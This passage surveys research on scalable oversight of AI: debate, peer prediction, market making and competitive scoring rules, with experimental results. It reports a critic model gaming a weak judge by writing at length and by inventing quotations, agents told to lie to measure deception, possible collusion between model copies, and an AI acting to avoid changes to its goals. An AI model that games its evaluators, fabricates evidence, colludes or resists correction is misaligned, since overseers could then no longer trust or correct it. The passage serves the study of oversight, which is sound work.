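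In early tests, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In one prompt, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned from the reward to attack them anyway, often over ambiguities in the problem's wording.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. Bob now invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. So rebuttals can help in training with a weak judge, even though they made no difference to the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' study.

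In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that has learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

It is unclear whether the critic has to learn along with the model that proposes solutions. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming tasks, choosing the solutions that did best with the judge lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing critiques in the same way brought no clear further gain. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

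One possible reason is that Alice can learn to exploit a fixed critic over many training steps, and choosing among ten or twenty solutions wouldn't reveal this. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also covered only 28 questions, and the group says its method can't detect small gains from a better critic.

These experiments all used fairly simple debates, with one solution and a few short speeches. Guan and Hou made the only attempt to train models on the more elaborate prover-estimator protocol, but their models were too small to play it well.

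### The reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. Suppose a judge believes whatever the model says. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, but the model would lose nothing by lying. Their alternative is the *agent score difference*:

agent score difference = ln p_true − ln p_false.

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0.

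The difference in average reward between true and false answers is a better basis for comparing mechanisms, because a difference in average reward also drives training in the sycophancy formula. It doesn't depend on how often today's models tell the truth, and it makes an unaided judge, which rewards whichever answer it already believed, a usable baseline.

The researchers tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five versions of stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator. To avoid infinite scores they used a quadratic version, which works out as 2 × (p_true − p_false) and can't exceed 2:

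| Method | Agent score difference | p_true − p_false |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive, but only slightly stronger than letting the judge decide alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument without questions, so talking to the agent seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. The test was small, the problems were easy and the models are now old.

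The measure may understate how well deception works, because the researchers told the agents to lie, and a model that had learned to deceive might do it better. It is also an average, so it can obscure rare cases in which a lie earns a very high reward, and those may be the dangerous ones.

### Comparing debate with peer prediction

The same measure could apply to peer prediction. A researcher would submit a true and a false answer to the same question, keep the other agents' reports fixed, and subtract one payment from the other. The result would depend heavily on those other reports.

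In the program-review example, let "warning" be the true answer for a flawed program and "clean" for a sound one. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, a true answer earns this much more than a false one on average:

| Colleague | Program | Extra payment for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Flawed | 1.08 |
| Honest | Sound | 0.12 |
| Always writes "clean" | Either | 0 |
| Honest, but takes a harmless coding pattern for a warning | Sound, with the pattern | −1.34 |

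A fair test of peer prediction would need to report results for several kinds of peers, including peers who lie or share a mistake. A fair test of debate would likewise need to report results for several kinds of opponents, because the result depends on whether the opponent can see the error.

The units also have to match, because doubling every payment doubles the difference between what true and false answers earn without making the mechanism any better at separating them. Researchers could divide the difference by the standard deviation of the payments, or count how often the true answer earns more. Qiu and colleagues did something close to the second when they compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. To add debate to that test, a researcher could use the same questions and agents, have the small expert model judge the debates too, and give both methods the same amount of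 computation.

No published study seems to have tested both judged debate and a peer-scored mechanism on the same questions. Chen et al. and Qiu et al. tested their peer-scored mechanisms with different tasks, models and measures of success from those in the debate experiments.

The two sets of experiments share only a rough baseline, a model judge that reads an answer without help. In Elasky and colleagues' three stronger pairs, adding a critic improved on that baseline and kept the judge useful for longer in training. Peer prediction did better than small judges at detecting deception but worse than a larger judge at recognising correct answers. The judges, questions and measures all differed, so these results don't show which method is better.

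## Using debate and elicitation mechanisms together

A supervisor can combine debate with payments for forecasts or for matching reports. Prover-estimator debate partly does this, because the estimator states probabilities and loses points when they are wrong. Other designs combine them more fully, but researchers have tested only a few, mostly in small experiments.

### Market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, uses two models and a person:

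1. The *forecaster* reads a yes-or-no question and predicts the probability that the person will finally give to "yes".
2. The *adversary* writes an argument intended to move that forecast as far as possible.
3. The forecaster reads the argument and forecasts again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

At every step, the developer rewards the forecaster for being close to that final probability and rewards the adversary for the size of each change. After training, the developer keeps only the forecaster.

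Suppose the question is whether a program has a serious flaw, and the forecaster starts at 10%. The adversary shows an input that crashes the program, the forecast rises to 80%, and the adversary earns 0.7. The adversary then points out that the program will never receive such an input, the forecast falls to 15%, and the adversary earns 0.65 more. A well-trained forecaster would expect both arguments and say 15% at the start, so the adversary could not gain anything.

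Hubinger argues that a stable forecast should take account of every argument the adversary could make, whereas a debate covers only the two positions the debaters defend. The adversary has to be *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could hold back the correction and earn more by moving the forecast up and down many times. Debaters can plan within a debate but must not plan across debates. Hubinger sees the adversary's stricter requirement as an advantage because he expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. Nobody knows yet whether either check would work.

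One reader objected that market making demands more of the person than debate does. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two at a time. In a debate, ten rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single number, which the person can check. In market making, the person has to do all 1,023 additions to reach the total without trusting the adversary. Hubinger replied that the person could rely on the forecaster's answers to smaller questions, such as the sum of each half. This works for sums, but many questions have no obvious smaller version, and two wrong answers could support each other.

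Training may also fail to converge. If the forecaster always gives the right answer, the adversary earns nothing, so it might learn to choose its arguments at random to be less predictable. Even a stable forecast only predicts what the person will believe, so if the person finds a false argument more convincing than any reply to it, the forecaster learns to predict the false belief.

Cameron Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) was small and left out the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version on 16 models, also without training. One model played both roles and judged claims directly instead of predicting a person's view. Compared with the model's first answer, accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models, depending on the dataset. The change was between −1 and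 +3 points for GPT models and between −1 and +5 for Llama models. Some of the gain could come from answering several times. The paper also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but it assumes that both roles act in good faith, so the test provides little evidence about an adversary that misleads.

### Forecasters who compete

Scoring forecasters against each other addresses a problem with ordinary scoring rules, which can reward a forecaster for steering a decision toward the option that is easiest to predict. In the earlier example, a reviewer scored best by getting the supervisor to ship program B, which was certain to be broken, instead of program A, which had a 10% chance of a flaw.

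Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes this incentive by asking two reviewers for forecasts and paying each of them

own score − the other reviewer's score.

The supervisor ships the program that received the lowest forecast chance of failure from either reviewer. If both reviewers lie and the supervisor ships B, both predict its failure equally well and score zero. But if one honestly reports a 10% chance that A will fail while the other reports 100%, the supervisor ships A, and the honest reviewer scores 0.81 on average under the quadratic rule. Neither reviewer gains by steering the supervisor toward a program whose outcome is easier to predict, because that helps both equally.

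Hudson proves that the supervisor picks the best option in every equilibrium. Forecasters do strictly best by being honest about that option, but honesty about the others is only one of several equally good choices. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee this whatever the supervisor's preferences. In simulations with eight possible actions, models trained with the zero-sum rule became more accurate and more useful to the decision maker, while models trained with an ordinary score learned to steer decisions toward predictable outcomes. The theorem assumes that the forecasters have the same information, and Hudson leaves the more general case open.

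Two forecasters can't gain as a pair by colluding, because their payments add up to zero. If there are three forecasters, two can gain at the third's expense. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) notes that competitive scoring rules allow colluders to make a riskless profit, just as ordinary scoring rules do. For example, if two forecasters believe 44% and 4% and both report 24%, they gain about 0.04 points in total from the third, whatever happens.

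### Finding the details that matter

A forecast can also mislead by leaving out a distinction. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a manager choosing between old and new software:

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
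| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If an expert reports only "success" and "failure", and the manager values each group at the average of its outcomes, the new software looks better, 7.75 to 7.40. Separating minor from major failures makes the old software look better, 7.90 to 7.38. Separating the two kinds of success doesn't change the choice, so the manager doesn't need that detail.

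A proof shows that no score can reliably make a single expert give the simplest sufficient list of outcomes. When no detail matters, the vaguest list has to earn the most. The expert can then submit that list even when details do matter, because the manager can't see what is missing.

Two experts can solve the problem. One proposes a list, and the other may split its outcomes further. The first expert earns more for a simpler list, but if the split changes the manager's decision, the second expert wins a large bonus taken from the first. In equilibrium, the first expert gives the simplest list for which no further detail could change the decision, and the second repeats it. If the first expert can reply with further splits, the result is instead the simplest list that leads to the decision the manager would make with full information. This resembles a debate in which the experts can only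 add detail, which leaves less room for misleading rhetoric. These results assume a forecast that both experts already know. If there isn't one, the researchers add Hudson's joint score to keep the forecasts honest too.

One model can play both experts. A chain of copies each sees the previous copy's list and submits a new one, and each earns

gain in simplicity + bonus for changing the decision − penalty if the next copy changes it back or changes it again.

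Hudson and colleagues argue that copies without memory have no incentive to collude. Each copy gains by exposing an omission in the previous list, and the previous copy can't reward it later for not doing so. This argument holds only if each copy maximizes its own score alone. Most of the bonuses and penalties cancel over the whole chain, so the total depends mainly on how simple the final list is. A model that maximized the total would therefore do best if its copies all settled on the vaguest list. The version with two separate roles doesn't have this weakness, because its scores always add up to zero.

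The researchers tested the idea on code. Claude Opus 5 chose tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 decide, from the results alone, which of two programs was better. Opus gave nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for tests. Strong requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but made the tests less useful. Describing the two-expert game in the prompt gave higher accuracy with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts, though the researchers ran only the game's first move. They also trained eight open-weight models with the chain's rewards. Six of them learned to use fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly for only one.

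### Paying the judges of a debate

In these designs, the person or model making the decision receives no reward, but some debate experiments have rewarded judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged debates about a passage they couldn't see, and the researchers ranked both judges and debaters by average score. Judges lost points for letting debates run long, so they had a reason to stop once another turn would add little. But the judges were easy to score because the researchers knew the right answers.

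For unverifiable questions, a supervisor could pay judges by comparing their verdicts:

1. The supervisor collects a batch of similar questions, such as whether each of 100 programs has a serious flaw.
2. Alice and Bob debate each program, with a zero-sum reward.
3. Several judges read the debate and report verdicts without seeing each other's.
4. The majority verdict decides whether Alice or Bob wins.
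5. The judges earn the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, which rewards matching verdicts on the same program and subtracts matches on different ones.
6. A trusted reviewer inspects a few randomly chosen programs, and the judges' payment for those depends on matching the reviewer.

No published experiment seems to have tested this whole procedure. Its parts have different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Part | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds | Tests so far |
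|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges can find flaws unaided | Debaters are about equally able, and judges can check the decisive point | Many, on questions with known answers |
| Several judges | Any one judge is reliable | Judges make mostly independent mistakes | Several, with mixed results |
| Peer score | The supervisor can grade every verdict | Questions are alike, and judges have no easier signal to agree on | Peer Elicitation Games, without a debate |
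| Spot checks | Judges will choose the honest equilibrium unaided | Trusted answers are available for an unpredictable sample | Mainly theory, for peer grading |

Judges should report separately because discussion can spread errors. In Kota's experiment, models became less accurate after reading each other's answers. Reading the same debate can have a similar effect.

### When one speaker persuades every judge

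Suppose half the programs are flawed. Judges who check the decisive point themselves are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Judges who side with the more persuasive speaker are right 80% of the time, but if they read the same transcript, they all make the same mistakes. If each judge reads a separate debate about the same program, the more persuasive speaker might be wrong in one debate and right in another. With three judges, the results are:

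| | Judges check | Judges follow the speaker, same transcript | Judges follow the speaker, independent debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 97.2% | 80% | 89.6% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 99.9% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Average peer payment | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Average payment on a spot check | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When judges share a transcript, the peer score is highest for the least reliable verdicts. A judge who checks while a colleague follows the speaker scores only 0.24, but would score 0.50 by following the speaker too. Judges can use the speaker's persuasiveness to agree without checking, just as reviewers could use file names to agree without reading any code, but here the supervisor supplies the signal.

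Judges who check earn an extra 0.10 points on each program the supervisor inspects, but the supervisor would have to inspect more than 64% of the programs before a group that checked earned more than one that followed the speaker. If the supervisor instead pays a flat fee for uninspected programs, judges no longer earn more on them by following the speaker. A few spot checks are then enough if the extra points are worth more to the judges than the effort of checking.

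Using different models as judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Standard methods of reweighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

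Hossain and colleagues found that three frontier judges from different companies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the best three judges was still more accurate than a majority vote of this mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%, so a more independent panel can be less accurate. The researchers suggest using a small set of trusted answers to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

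None of these judges had read a debate. A good debate could reduce their shared errors by pointing them out, but a misleading debate could lead them to share new errors.

### Different transcripts or different evidence

If each judge reads an independent debate, the peer score is again higher for checking (0.32) than for following the speaker (0.18). But the same debaters may repeat a misleading argument in a new debate. In the example, following the speaker scores higher than checking when the correlation between mistakes in different debates exceeds about 0.44. The mistakes of the three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' tests had a correlation of 0.56, although those judges had all read the same answers.

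Different debaters would probably help more, and so might different evidence. One debate could cover the program's test results and another its source code, so that an argument about one wouldn't affect the judge of the other. The judges' verdicts would then be closer to the separate signals that peer prediction assumes. But each judge would see less, and some flaws show up only when somebody compares the code with the tests. The supervisor could have the judges report separately first and then give all the evidence to a final judge who takes no part in the peer payment, though this is also untested.

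### Using peer scores to choose what to debate

The supervisor can also reverse the order by having several models answer each question, then quickly comparing their answers to decide which questions to debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a reason to choose questions on which the models disagree. Debate can help a judge only if it adds information to the original answers, and the paper looks for such information in cases where the two models predict different things.

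Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and debate settles 90% of their disagreements correctly:

| Correlation between errors | Questions debated | Both models wrong, so no debate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 93.6% |

When the models make the same errors, the procedure requires fewer debates but is less accurate. The supervisor could also have the models debate a random sample of the questions on which they agree, and tell one model to argue against the shared answer.

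For free-text answers, the supervisor could use a score like that of Qiu and colleagues. Discarding low-scoring answers without a debate would be risky, because correct answers scored lower than wrong ones with some of their experts. Low scores might still help the supervisor decide what to debate first. Kota similarly suggests sending only uncertain or disputed questions to people, but no published study seems to have used a peer score to select questions for debate.

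### The Alignment Project's agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on related problems through its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, AISI seeks incentives that lead strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. It asks when debate fails if an AI has aims of its own, and whether restricting the form of the AI's messages would make it reveal more.

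The agenda also describes where standard economic models may not fit AI. Economists usually treat an agent's goals as fixed, but training can change an AI's goals in response to its behaviour. An AI that knows this may act to avoid being changed. AI models might also collude in ways that people can't, for example by showing each other their code or reasoning. The agenda raises the question of what "independence" between models must mean for safety protocols to work. It doesn't mention peer prediction, but a panel of paid judges would also depend on such independence.

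AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, selected from more than 800 applications, and put the project's total funding at £27 million. One grant went to a team including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Part of the team's research is on AI systems built to remember or deliberately forget. This research could help explain when copies of one model can check each other without colluding.
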